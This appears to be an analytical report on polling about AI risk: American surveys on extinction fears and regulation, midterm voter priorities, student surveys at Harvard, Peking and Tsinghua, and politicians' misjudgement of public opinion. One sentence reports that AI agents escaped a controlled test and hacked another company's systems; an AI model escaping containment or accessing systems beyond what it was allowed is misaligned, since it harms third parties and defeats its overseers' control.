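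Reuters and Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said so in the four days to 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest share so far. The September poll surveyed 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's margin was similar, the margin on the difference between the two months is about 4 points, so the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. Only 11% called the effect positive, and the remaining half were unsure or gave no answer.

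### Belief in a threat to humanity

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the most direct recent result. It found that 38% of American adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

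The 73% in Quinnipiac's headline can include people who don't expect a catastrophe. "Could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes, and a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% has good reason to be concerned about it. In the two 2023 polls discussed earlier, Americans' median estimates of the risk were 1% and 15%.

Quinnipiac's 73% is 12 points higher than the 61% who told Reuters/Ipsos in May 2023 that AI could put humankind's future at risk, but a change in wording can easily produce a difference that large. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned about a possibility, while Reuters/Ipsos asked whether the possibility was real. The two polls therefore don't show that belief in the threat has grown.

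Quinnipiac also asked Americans which of two dangers worried them more. Humans using AI to harm humanity was the choice of 52%, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm themselves. People in the first group may still take extinction seriously, since their answer covers cases such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen, which could kill a great many people. But a politician who took the 73% as a demand for rules to keep AI under human control would be responding to a worry that most of those people rank second.

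### Support for regulation

Americans agree more about regulation than about anything else in these surveys. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, while 86% supported and 9% opposed requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

Pollsters add phrases such as "even if it slows down" to make people weigh a proposal against its drawbacks, but this phrase may have little effect because most people don't consider slower AI development a drawback. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Competition with other countries is a better test because many people care about it. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which mattered more, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose keeping the United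 States ahead of the rest of the world. Nine months earlier, Fox had given voters a similar choice that named China, and about 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach.

Support is lower, but still above half, when people judge what the government has done. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,330 adult citizens in an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The government hasn’t done enough to regulate AI* (May 2026).

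Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) in which 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". In March 2023, when Public First asked a question that also let people say they were content with the pace, only 33% wanted AI to slow down. Thinking AI is moving too fast isn't quite the same as wanting it slowed, and the two pollsters sample differently. But since both questions had a middle option, the 31-point gap probably reflects some real change.

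More people want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac offered four options about pace, 47% of respondents chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. In the Wisconsin survey, a similar share (26.5%) agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits, while 49.5% disagreed.

People agree much less on who should regulate AI. When Fox asked voters to pick one overseer, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The industry's narrow lead seems at odds with Quinnipiac's finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and with the Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which most people wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The Fox survey is nine months older, and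 some voters may have picked the industry because they thought nobody else understands the technology. A member of Congress can't tell from the 86% support for safety standards whether people want Congress to write them.

### Republicans and Democrats

Democrats and Republicans in the United States barely differed in late 2025 on how dangerous they thought AI was. Eom and colleagues found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. The majority that favored more regulation in Annenberg's 2026 survey also included both parties, and most Democrats and most Republicans in AP-NORC's October poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

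The parties do differ about speed. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. Much of this gap seems to come from asking about speed rather than risk. Fox found in December 2025 that Democrats already favoured a slower pace more than Republicans did, only two months after the Wisconsin survey had found no party difference on risk. When people are asked whether AI is moving too fast, they may also judge the government and the companies in charge, and 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. The issue may also have become more partisan during the year, if Trump's resistance to calls for a slowdown reassured Republicans who trust him and alarmed Democrats who don't.

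About 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped to deal with it. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that either party could gain if it persuaded people it had the right approach. That would be harder on an issue such as abortion, where most voters already know which party they agree with.

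### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, found that 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50% in the United States. Italy, Greece, Australia and Brazil were close to the American level, while the share in South Korea was only 16%.

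South Koreans are far calmer about AI than Americans, even though their country is also rich and uses AI widely, so wealth and exposure can't be the whole explanation for American worry. Distrust of politics doesn't seem to fully explain it either. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) describes 2025 surveys in which about a third of Americans named politics and government as their country's top problem, one of the highest shares among 107 countries. South Koreans named it about as often.

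Whether the British are more concerned than Americans depends on the measure. When Public First put the CAIS statement to the British public, 48% agreed and 12% disagreed, while Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. Americans were more likely to agree, but the ratio of agreement to disagreement was higher in Britain, at four to one compared with a little over two to one. The measures give different answers because 40% of the British took neither side, compared with 15% of Americans. This gap could reflect national temperament, or just how the two pollsters treat people who have no opinion.

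### How much AI weighs with voters

None of the questions so far asked people to weigh AI against their other concerns. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, allows a rough comparison. Registered voters rated how important each of sixteen issues was to their vote in the November congressional elections. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, compared with 84% for the economy, 68% for healthcare and 59% for immigration.

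The 44% figure is almost the same as those for gun policy (45%) and abortion (46%), both of which have decided elections. But the sixteen percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight of the sixteen issues very important. An issue could be one of those eight and have no effect on which candidate the voter chose.

The share of people who choose AI falls when a question lets them choose fewer issues. AP-NORC asked registered voters in October what should be among the highest priorities for the next Congress. About 4 in 10 chose new laws regulating AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*. Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters’ Priorities* reports that the leading issues were lowering the cost of living (80%) and ending the war with Iran (68%). An October CNN poll, covered by the Romanian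 news channel Antena 3, required voters to name a single top concern. The economy came first, followed by corruption in government (19%) and the state of American democracy (18%). No other issue got above 10%.

| What voters had to do (October 2026) | AI | Economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether each issue was very important to their vote (Pew) | 44% | 84% |
| Say whether it should be among Congress's highest priorities (AP-NORC) | about 40% | 80% |
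| Name one top concern (CNN) | 10% or less | in first place |

A single-choice question doesn't count people who rank an issue second, so AI probably matters more to voters than the bottom row suggests, but less than the top row suggests.

The two October polls from AP-NORC show the gap between opinion and priority most clearly, because the same organisation ran both in the same month. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about 4 in 10 voters wanted Congress to make AI laws one of its highest priorities. The two groups aren't identical, since not every adult is a registered voter, and some people may want the president or the states to act instead of Congress. But those differences seem too small to explain why the second figure is half the first.

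The parties differ on this measure in a way they did not on risk. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters who backed Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those who backed Republicans. This 20-point gap is modest by American standards. The gap on environment and climate policy was 51 points (66% to 15%).

### The midterm voter polls

Polls of American voters on election day, 3 November 2026, seem at first to contradict this. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters. A campaigner could turn that into a claim that most Americans had voted on AI.

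The item is a double-barrelled question, meaning that it asks about two things but accepts only one answer. Data centres are warehouses of computers, and many companies are building them to train and run AI. People who live nearby complain of noise and worry about their water supply and electricity bills. A retired man in Ohio whose bill has gone up, a programmer who can't find work, a woman who believes that AI may kill her children, and a builder who hopes for a contract could all truthfully say that AI data centres were a major factor in their vote. If over half of voters gave that answer, anywhere from almost none to nearly all of them could have done so because they fear extinction.

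CBS News's findings suggest that opposition to data centres comes from local grievances. Earlier in the year, people sceptical of having a data centre in their area mostly cited the environment and the strain on resources, although more thought it would be good for local tax revenue than bad. In every state with a close Senate race, a majority opposed having one in their own community. Some winning candidates, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, had made data centres central to their campaigns.

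Voters' views on local data centres reflect their opinions of AI as well as concerns about noise and water. Those who thought AI does more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But "more harm than good" covers lost jobs, cheating in schools and fake videos as well as extinction, so this pattern doesn't show which harms voters had in mind.

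Pew avoided the problem by asking about AI and data centres separately. While 44% called AI very important to their vote, 61% said they dislike political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% said they like such leaders. Even Republican voters disliked them, by 44% to 14%. Data centres give politicians a clear position to take and a visible local project to stop, which the risk of extinction from AI does not.

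The broader results of the voter polls agree with those from October. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes the Associated Press version, in which most of the roughly 80,000 voters surveyed said the top issue facing the country was the economy or the state of democracy. These results do not independently confirm the CBS News figures, however. According to the Wikipedia article *2026 United States elections*, CBS News, the Associated Press, CNN and three other news organisations all relied on one survey in 2026, run by the research firm SSRS.

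A pollster could use a conjoint experiment to measure how much extinction matters to voters when they choose a candidate. Voters would see pairs of invented candidates whose positions vary at random. One candidate might want binding limits on the most dangerous AI systems and higher taxes, and the other neither. Over many such pairs, the pollster could work out how many votes the position on AI wins or loses, and what voters would give up for it. The choices are still hypothetical, but they make people trade one thing for another, which people don't have to do when they rate an issue "very important".

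### Wide but shallow

A sceptic can make a strong case from these numbers that public concern about AI puts little electoral pressure on politicians. Nearly everyone wants guardrails, but people give up nothing by saying so, and support falls each time a question introduces a competing consideration. Most people see the risk as falling on society more than on themselves. A legislator who ignored AI in 2026 would have disappointed 8 in 10 adults and perhaps lost very few votes. On this view, a poll reporting 86% support for safety standards shows that people approve of them, but not that they would vote against a politician who failed to act.

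People can vote on a problem without feeling personally threatened by it. In a 1981 article on "sociotropic" voting, the political scientists Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet found that Americans' votes followed their view of the national economy more closely than their own finances. A belief that AI is dangerous for the country could influence votes in the same way.

Low salience may also reflect the candidates as much as the voters. If neither party offers anything distinctive on AI, a person who cares deeply about it has no way to vote accordingly, and may truthfully report that it didn't affect her choice. With 4 in 10 Americans trusting neither party on the subject, many voters could be in this position. An issue can also decide a close race by moving a small share of voters. If 3% of the electorate switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the gap between the two would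 change by 6 points. The 2026 polls don't show that such a group exists, but a ranking of issues by average importance wouldn't reveal one.

More hopefully for campaigners, salience can rise fast, and legislators can act before it falls. On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed nineteen children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. Gallup (2022) found shortly afterwards that 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important to their vote, level with the economy at the top of the list. Congress passed a federal law on gun violence in June. By October the share had fallen by 17 points, and gun policy was back in the middle of the list. The new law may have satisfied some people, while others had presumably moved on.

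Events in 2026 offered a small test of whether news changes public opinion about AI, and opinion moved very little. Over the summer OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity. In that month's Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed reports of the big AI firms' appeals to slow down. The share who saw AI as having a negative effect on society rose by 3 points between August and September, though that rise is uncertain. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. In October AI was still eleventh on Pew's list. Pew's comparison with 2022 doesn't include AI, so it may have ranked lower before the summer.

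This is weak evidence against the hopeful reply, because the events were so different. Nobody died in the hacking incident, and its victim was a company. Gun policy also had well-known bills and organised groups on both sides long before Uvalde, so voters knew what they were asking for. An AI accident that killed people might have a much larger effect.

Even then, voters might not draw the conclusion that people worried about extinction want them to. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so any event that makes voters think more about the risk has to be a smaller disaster of some particular kind. If an AI system shut down a hospital network, voters might well demand better protection for hospitals, and a legislator could give them that without addressing whether companies should build more powerful systems.

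## What student surveys find and why students are asked

Students are a small part of the electorate, and many young people don't vote. The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 33% of Americans aged 18 to 29 said a month before the midterms that they would definitely vote, down from 40% before the midterms of 2018 and 2022. A survey of retirees would therefore be more useful to a campaigner who wanted to show a senator how many votes she could lose over AI.

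People usually survey students about AI for three reasons. Some students will become ministers, executives and editors, so their answers might show what future elites will think. Universities can act on what their students tell them without waiting for a legislature. Young people may also change their minds before everyone else does, in which case their answers would show where public opinion is heading.

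### Which young people a survey reaches

A campus census invites every student at a university to take part. If all of them answered, the result would have no sampling error, but usually few do. The Harvard survey of April 2024 went to all of the college's roughly 7,000 undergraduates, but only 326, about one in twenty, chose to respond, so it produced a self-selected sample rather than a census.

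A campus convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach, such as the users of a student message board or the people in a lecture hall. Researchers can collect a thousand answers in a few days this way, but having many respondents doesn't make them typical of the campus.

Despite its name, the Harvard Youth Poll surveys a national sample of young adults in the United States, including those who aren't students. Harvard undergraduates help to run it. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), only 21% of respondents attended a four-year college and 58% weren't studying at all.

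A survey of Harvard students can be useful to Harvard's deans even if those students are unlike other young people. A national sample is much better for predicting American opinion. The future-elites argument requires a sample of the students who will later hold power, and nobody can identify them in advance.

### The Harvard survey of April 2024

The Harvard Undergraduate Association, the college's student government, commissioned the survey and ran it with three student groups. One was the AI Safety Student Team, whose members work on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and at least two of the report's four authors belonged to it. Those authors therefore had a stake in how students answered the question about extinction. But Hirabayashi and colleagues published every question, along with free-text answers that suggest only a minority worried about extinction.

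The survey ran from 18 to 24 April. The organisers advertised it in the association's email update and on the student houses' mailing lists, and gave $10 gift cards to 100 randomly chosen respondents.

Besides its surplus of computer science students, the sample had too few social scientists, though it matched the college in gender and class year. Of the 273 students who passed the attention check, 98 had taken a computer science class on AI, which is more than a third. The researchers thought the imbalance had little effect on the results, and a rough calculation suggests they were right, at least for one question. About 40% of the whole sample, or 109 students, expected AI to be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years. Around half of those who had taken an AI class expected this, or 49 students. That leaves 60 of the other 175, or 34%. If only a tenth of all Harvard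 undergraduates had taken such a class, the share for the whole college would be

0.10 × 50% + 0.90 × 34% ≈ 36%

The correction is only about four points, though it leaves out self-selection among students of the same subject.

About 40% of the students also agreed with the CAIS statement. Agreement was higher among those who had taken an AI class, and if the two groups held the same views, a difference that large would appear by chance in only about one in 200 surveys. The class may have persuaded them, or students who already thought AI would become very powerful may have been more eager to take it. Men were somewhat more likely to agree than women, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

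Extinction was a side issue in the survey as a whole. Nearly nine in ten students used generative AI, and about a quarter of the users said they went to office hours or did the required reading less often because of it. Around 45% worried that AI would harm their career plans, and the share was similar for nearly every intended career, from finance to public health. In the written answers, job loss, overreliance on AI (17 answers) and misinformation (16) all came up more often than extinction (9).

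The recommendations to the university mostly follow these everyday concerns. Hirabayashi and colleagues suggested free access to a paid version of ChatGPT or Claude, consistent rules on AI in coursework, and career advice that takes automation into account. They also proposed courses on AI's future impact, which over half of the students wanted, and named existential risk as one possible topic. The report also recommended mental health support and warned of possible crises caused by automation or loss of meaning, but the questionnaire had no question about students' mental health.

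### What Harvard did afterwards

Harvard soon did one of the things the report had recommended. In the summer of 2024, it announced that College students would get access to ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for universities (Knight, 2024, *AI is Changing our World. It's Time Harvard Recognizes That*). Someone could easily cite this as an example of a student survey changing policy.

The evidence that the survey influenced Harvard is weak, though, because the university was already moving in this direction. In 2023, The Harvard Crimson reported that Harvard's IT department was developing an "AI Sandbox", a secure site where staff and students could use several language models. That year, according to The Harvard Crimson's *AI Shapes Classroom Embrace*, the dean of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences asked the physicist Christopher Stubbs to advise her on AI. Harvard could hardly have offered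 ChatGPT Edu much sooner, with or without a survey, because OpenAI didn't launch it until the end of May 2024.

Claw Times, summarising an article in the student newspaper, quotes Stubbs as saying that the university wanted "equity of access across the student population". Hirabayashi and colleagues had made the same argument, reporting that among students who used AI, 40% of those without financial aid paid for it, compared with 20% of those who received aid. This fits the idea that the report mattered, but equal access is an obvious reason for any university to buy software for everyone, and administrators could easily have thought of it themselves. No evidence, such as an email or committee paper citing the survey, shows that the report influenced the decision.

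The proposal for more courses has the same timing problem. Harvard Magazine's *How is Artificial Intelligence Being Taught at Harvard?* (2024) describes the college's first overview course on AI, which began in spring 2024, before the report came out. The report lists that course as an example of the kind it proposes adding.

Stubbs said that far fewer undergraduates used the free accounts than expected because students thought the university had provided them to catch plagiarism, which he denied. The survey had found that students used ChatGPT and that some couldn't or wouldn't pay for it, but it hadn't included a question about whether they would use an account that belonged to Harvard. It did include one about whether they worried about their conversations being exposed or used against them, but the recommendation on access doesn't mention that worry.

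Accounts conflict on what happened next. Claw Times says the Faculty of Arts and Sciences planned to end access to ChatGPT Edu after June 2026. Harvard FAS's *Expanded Access to Generative AI Tools at FAS* (2026) told staff and students they could keep their existing access if they submitted a request form by 15 June.

Universities are still a promising audience for surveys about AI on campus. They are far smaller than a national electorate, and they can change a course or a rule within a year. The findings can also be specific enough to show a vice-chancellor roughly what to fix. A British survey from May 2026 by King's College London covered about 4,000 people, including 1,000 university students. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) reports that 60% of the students thought their university could prepare them well for a job market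 shaped by AI, while 36% thought it was doing so. A third said their university encouraged them to use AI, another third said it discouraged them, and the rest had received no clear guidance.

A university can do much less about extinction. It can offer courses, hire researchers and speak in public, but it can't decide how fast companies develop AI. A student survey could affect that only if its results reached a legislature or a company, where a student government has no special standing.

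### Students at Peking and Tsinghua

In the same week as the Harvard survey, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University, about half at each. The researchers chose these universities, the most prestigious in China, partly because many of their graduates will have great influence on the country. Xi Jinping and his predecessor, Hu Jintao, both studied at Tsinghua. The researchers also expected these students to be unusually well informed about AI, since both universities have prominent AI programmes. Little Chinese polling on the subject was publicly available.

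The researchers recruited through "Treehole", an online platform at each university that only current students can use, and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan through the messaging app WeChat. This kept outsiders and bots away and made it hard to answer twice. It was still a convenience sample, because students who didn't use the platform couldn't take part. Men made up 60% of the respondents, which matched the researchers' estimate for the two universities, so they didn't weight the answers. Neither university publishes the figure, so they had estimated it from departmental announcements and other indirect sources.

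| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI will eventually be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| Developers should pause large-scale AI systems for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will develop safely without US–Chinese cooperation | 26% | 61% |
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | 17% | 64% |

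The students also ranked five possible causes of human extinction. They put misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Few Americans chose AI when Rethink Priorities asked them for the most likely cause, so this pattern isn't unique to China.

A different ranking put extinction much higher. When students ranked the dangers *from AI* by how much each concerned them, 27% put surveillance first, and existential risk received the second-most first places. The two rankings are compatible, because a student can consider extinction from AI very unlikely and still think it would be the worst thing AI could do.

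The survey found that 80% of the students were optimistic about AI and 85% supported regulating it, whereas optimists in other countries tend to want less regulation. Perhaps these students see regulation as a normal part of developing a technology rather than as a response to alarm. They may also have felt awkward saying that the government should keep out, because they had to supply a WeChat account to be paid. The researchers knew of no survey showing how readily people in China support government regulation of other things, so it is unclear whether 85% is high. But the students can't have been cautious in every answer, because their most common worry was surveillance, for which the Chinese state uses AI extensively.

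Technical education seems to be associated with different views in the two countries. Harvard students who had taken an AI class were more likely than others to expect AI to surpass humans. In China, students at Tsinghua, the more scientific of the two universities, were less likely to expect this than students at Peking. This gives little encouragement to Americans who hope that the next generation of Chinese officials will worry about AI because they understand the technology. The survey results are more encouraging for talks between the two governments, because most of the Chinese students thought safe development required cooperation with the United States, even though few feared extinction.

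### A lecture audience at Harvard

Another survey comes from Harvard but provides almost no evidence about its students' views. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a public talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and gave the talk. Of the roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed a questionnaire both before and after the talk. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates and nine were graduate students or postdocs, while thirteen were retired.

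These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and that self-selection affected more than their near-unanimous agreement with the CAIS statement. Before the talk, the median attendee put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power at about 50%, ten times the median in AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. Respondents to the Harvard version were told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers somewhat, but hardly tenfold. Nearly half of the attendees already knew a great deal about the arguments or described themselves as experts.

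Kestin and Soares compared each person's answers before and after the talk, so the changes are more informative than the estimates themselves. After the talk, 29 people gave a higher probability of catastrophe, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

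This is some evidence that an hour of argument can change newcomers' answers, but not strong evidence that it changes their beliefs for long, since they completed the second questionnaire straight after the talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report more concern. Another 40 attendees completed only the first questionnaire, and if some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the study would overstate the talk's effect.

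### Do young people lead the rest of the public?

If young people's views foreshadow everyone else's, their answers should change first and other age groups should follow. McClain and Park give Pew's results by age, which allow a simple test. The table shows the percentage of Americans more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
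| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in every year up to 2025. Concern among people over 50 rose by 16 points between 2022 and 2023, taking both older groups well above half, but young adults didn't reach a majority until three years later. Older people's answers in 2023 were a better predictor of young adults' later answers than young adults' own answers that year.

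Since 2024, concern has risen fastest among the young, by 16 points. It rose by only 4 points among people aged 30 to 49 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64, so there is little sign yet that older groups are following. Young adults were also more negative than most older adults in another poll from October 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

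Jobs seem to be a large part of why young adults have become more worried about AI, and whether the rest of the public follows depends partly on that reason. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. In the November 2025 Harvard Youth Poll, which surveyed 2,040 people from a randomly recruited panel, 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them and 14% expected it to create more. College students and young people without a degree gave nearly the same answers, so a national sample of young adults may be a reasonable substitute for a sample of students on this question.

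The summary of the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) reports that 59% of respondents saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. In the full results, 26% called it a major threat and 33% a minor one. Respondents also named, in their own words, the national issue that concerned them most. The pollsters sorted these answers into categories, some as small as 1% of the sample, such as housing, but none was for AI. Anyone who named AI is presumably among the 13% counted as "other mentions".

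By October 2026, 64% of young Americans considered AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security, but the new question is too different from the old one to show a trend. AI is one of many things that make this generation feel insecure. Peck and Talev (2026), in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump*, report that 79% considered rising prices and the cost of living a serious threat, and 68% said the same of trade wars.

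*Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34, in which 3% said they had lost a job to AI and 24% said they knew someone affected. The question could miss much of the harm because it leaves out graduates who can't find a first job.

Worry of this kind might be an age effect, which people lose as they get older. Someone looking for her first job has more to fear from automation than a 50-year-old surgeon, and she may worry less once she is established in a career. A cohort effect stays with a generation as it ages. In either case, young people's worry could spread to the rest of society, for instance if AI began to threaten surgeons' jobs too. But if it is mostly an age effect, today's young adults moving into senior government posts won't be enough to bring the worry there.

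British students are another reason not to treat "the young" as one group. In the King's College London survey, they were both more hopeful about AI and more pessimistic about its economic effects than the public, so a headline could accurately report either. 43% of students thought AI was positive for humanity, compared with 24% of the public, and 56% were excited about new job opportunities, twice the public's share. But about six in ten students expected AI to make the job market much tougher by the time they graduated, and a third expected job losses fast enough to trigger civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public.

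### From student opinion to the opinion of leaders

No study has yet been able to track whether students keep their views on AI once they reach positions of power. The first-year students who answered the Harvard survey in 2024 are due to graduate in 2027. For now, researchers can only ask how long the opinions people hold as students usually last, and whether opinions on AI are likely to last as long.

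Research on political attitudes offers some evidence that views formed at college can last. In the 1930s the social psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College, then a women's college in Vermont. Many came from wealthy conservative families and moved to the left at college. When Newcomb contacted them again about 25 years later, most had kept their college politics. If students' views on AI were as durable, surveys at elite universities would be valuable for forecasting the views of future elites.

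The Bennington women, though, had a general political outlook that they had discussed for years with friends and teachers. Agreeing with one sentence about AI in an online questionnaire is a much weaker commitment, and some students may have had no view until they read the sentence. Events will also test opinions about AI more severely than they test most political loyalties. A student who thinks in 2024 that machines won't outdo humans within 30 years may turn out to be wrong and have to change her mind.

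Pew's figures suggest that young adults have already changed their minds on a large scale. The survey draws a new sample each year, so the under-30s of 2026 aren't the same people as those of 2021. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young to take part in 2021, and they make up about five-twelfths of the group. Suppose the other seven-twelfths had kept the 31% concern of 2021. For the whole group to reach 55%, the share of concerned people among the newcomers, x, would have to satisfy

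(7/12) × 31% + (5/12) × x = 55%

which gives x ≈ 89%. It isn't plausible that nine in ten of the newcomers are more concerned than excited while fewer than a third of people a few years older are. Many of those who were young adults in 2021 must have become more concerned within five years. A legislator typically takes several times as long to get from university to office.

Even at the most prestigious universities, only a few students become leaders, and they may not think like their classmates. Of the 273 Harvard respondents, 40 said they were considering a career in politics. They would be a better sample of future legislators than the whole group, but there are few of them. If 40% of them agreed with the CAIS statement, the margin of error would be about ±15 points, even assuming they were a random sample of such students. Parties and companies also choose whom to promote, and leaders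 have to answer to voters, donors or shareholders. A senator who strongly agreed with the statement as a student could still vote against an AI law because an AI company employs thousands of people in her state.

For these reasons, a student survey is probably a weak guide to what ministers and chief executives will think about extinction risk decades later. It may be a better guide to broader attitudes, such as whether governments should regulate AI at all, because those are tied to the general outlook that lasted among the Bennington women. This is still a guess, since the Bennington evidence is from the last century and isn't about AI.

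People who expect rapid AI progress have another reason to doubt the future-elites argument. The average member of the US House of Representatives is in their late fifties, so most Harvard students who ever reach Congress will do so in the 2040s or later. About 40% of the students expected AI to surpass humans in almost everything by 2054. If that 40% are right, the most important decisions may be made before many of the students hold power.

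The argument works better for people who gain influence early. Many congressional aides are in their twenties, and AI companies hire researchers straight out of university. A student who graduates in May can be drafting questions for a Senate hearing by autumn, when her answers to a final-year survey are still a fair guide to what she thinks. Researchers could test this by surveying final-year students who have accepted jobs in legislators' offices, ministries and AI companies, and surveying them again two years later.

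## What officials believe the public thinks, and whether surveys correct them

An aide who wants to know what her senator's voters think about AI rarely has a good survey of the state. She guesses from phone calls, emails, meetings, local news and her own sense of the people there. Her guess is an example of perceived opinion, meaning what an official believes the public thinks, which may differ from what surveys show.

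Suppose 70% of a district want companies to test AI systems before release, but their representative believes only 45% do. If she tries to follow her voters, she will vote against a testing law. She would do the same if support rose to 80% but her estimate didn't change. A poll can therefore change how she represents her voters only by changing what she believes about them. It might raise her estimate or make her confident enough to act on the estimate she already had. A legislator who already favours the law may quote a poll without learning anything from it, but the poll then has an effect only if it changes the beliefs of the people she is trying to persuade.

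American officials often badly misjudge public opinion, at least as surveys measure it. There is much weaker evidence that giving them survey results corrects their mistakes.

### Politicians' guesses about their districts

Broockman and Skovron's *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017) is one of the largest studies of such guesses. It draws on 3,765 surveys that state legislators and candidates for state legislatures completed in 2012 and 2014. In the 2014 survey, politicians estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements such as "Ban assault rifles." The researchers compared these guesses with a 2014 survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording. About a fifth of the politicians they invited took part, a high share for a survey of politicians.

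| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Banning assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always available as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants with jobs and no felony convictions | 46% | 37% |
| Letting employers refuse, on religious grounds, to cover birth control | 44% | 47% |
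| Letting police question anyone they think may be in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On all seven policies, politicians thought their constituents were more conservative than the survey showed. Random mistakes by individual politicians would have roughly cancelled out. Republicans accounted for much of the error, but Democrats also overestimated their constituents' conservatism, which is hard to explain as wishful thinking.

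Politicians were much better at judging how their district compared with others than at estimating its level of support for a policy. Those from districts with more support gave higher guesses, and the relationship was nearly linear. Roughly speaking, they knew whether their district was more liberal than another but underestimated how liberal districts were overall. A survey could in principle supply the missing information, since it estimates the level of support directly.

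Broockman and Skovron think the most likely reason politicians overestimate the public's conservatism is that they hear from an unrepresentative group of people. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member's office to express an opinion, and Republicans were especially likely to contact politicians of their own party. Researchers later found the same error among representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, so American politics can't be the whole explanation.

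Officials may not make the same error about AI, which doesn't divide left from right as neatly as guns or abortion. But they could still easily hear from an unrepresentative group. A legislator who mostly meets AI companies might underestimate support for regulation, while one who gets many letters about extinction might overestimate how many voters think about it.

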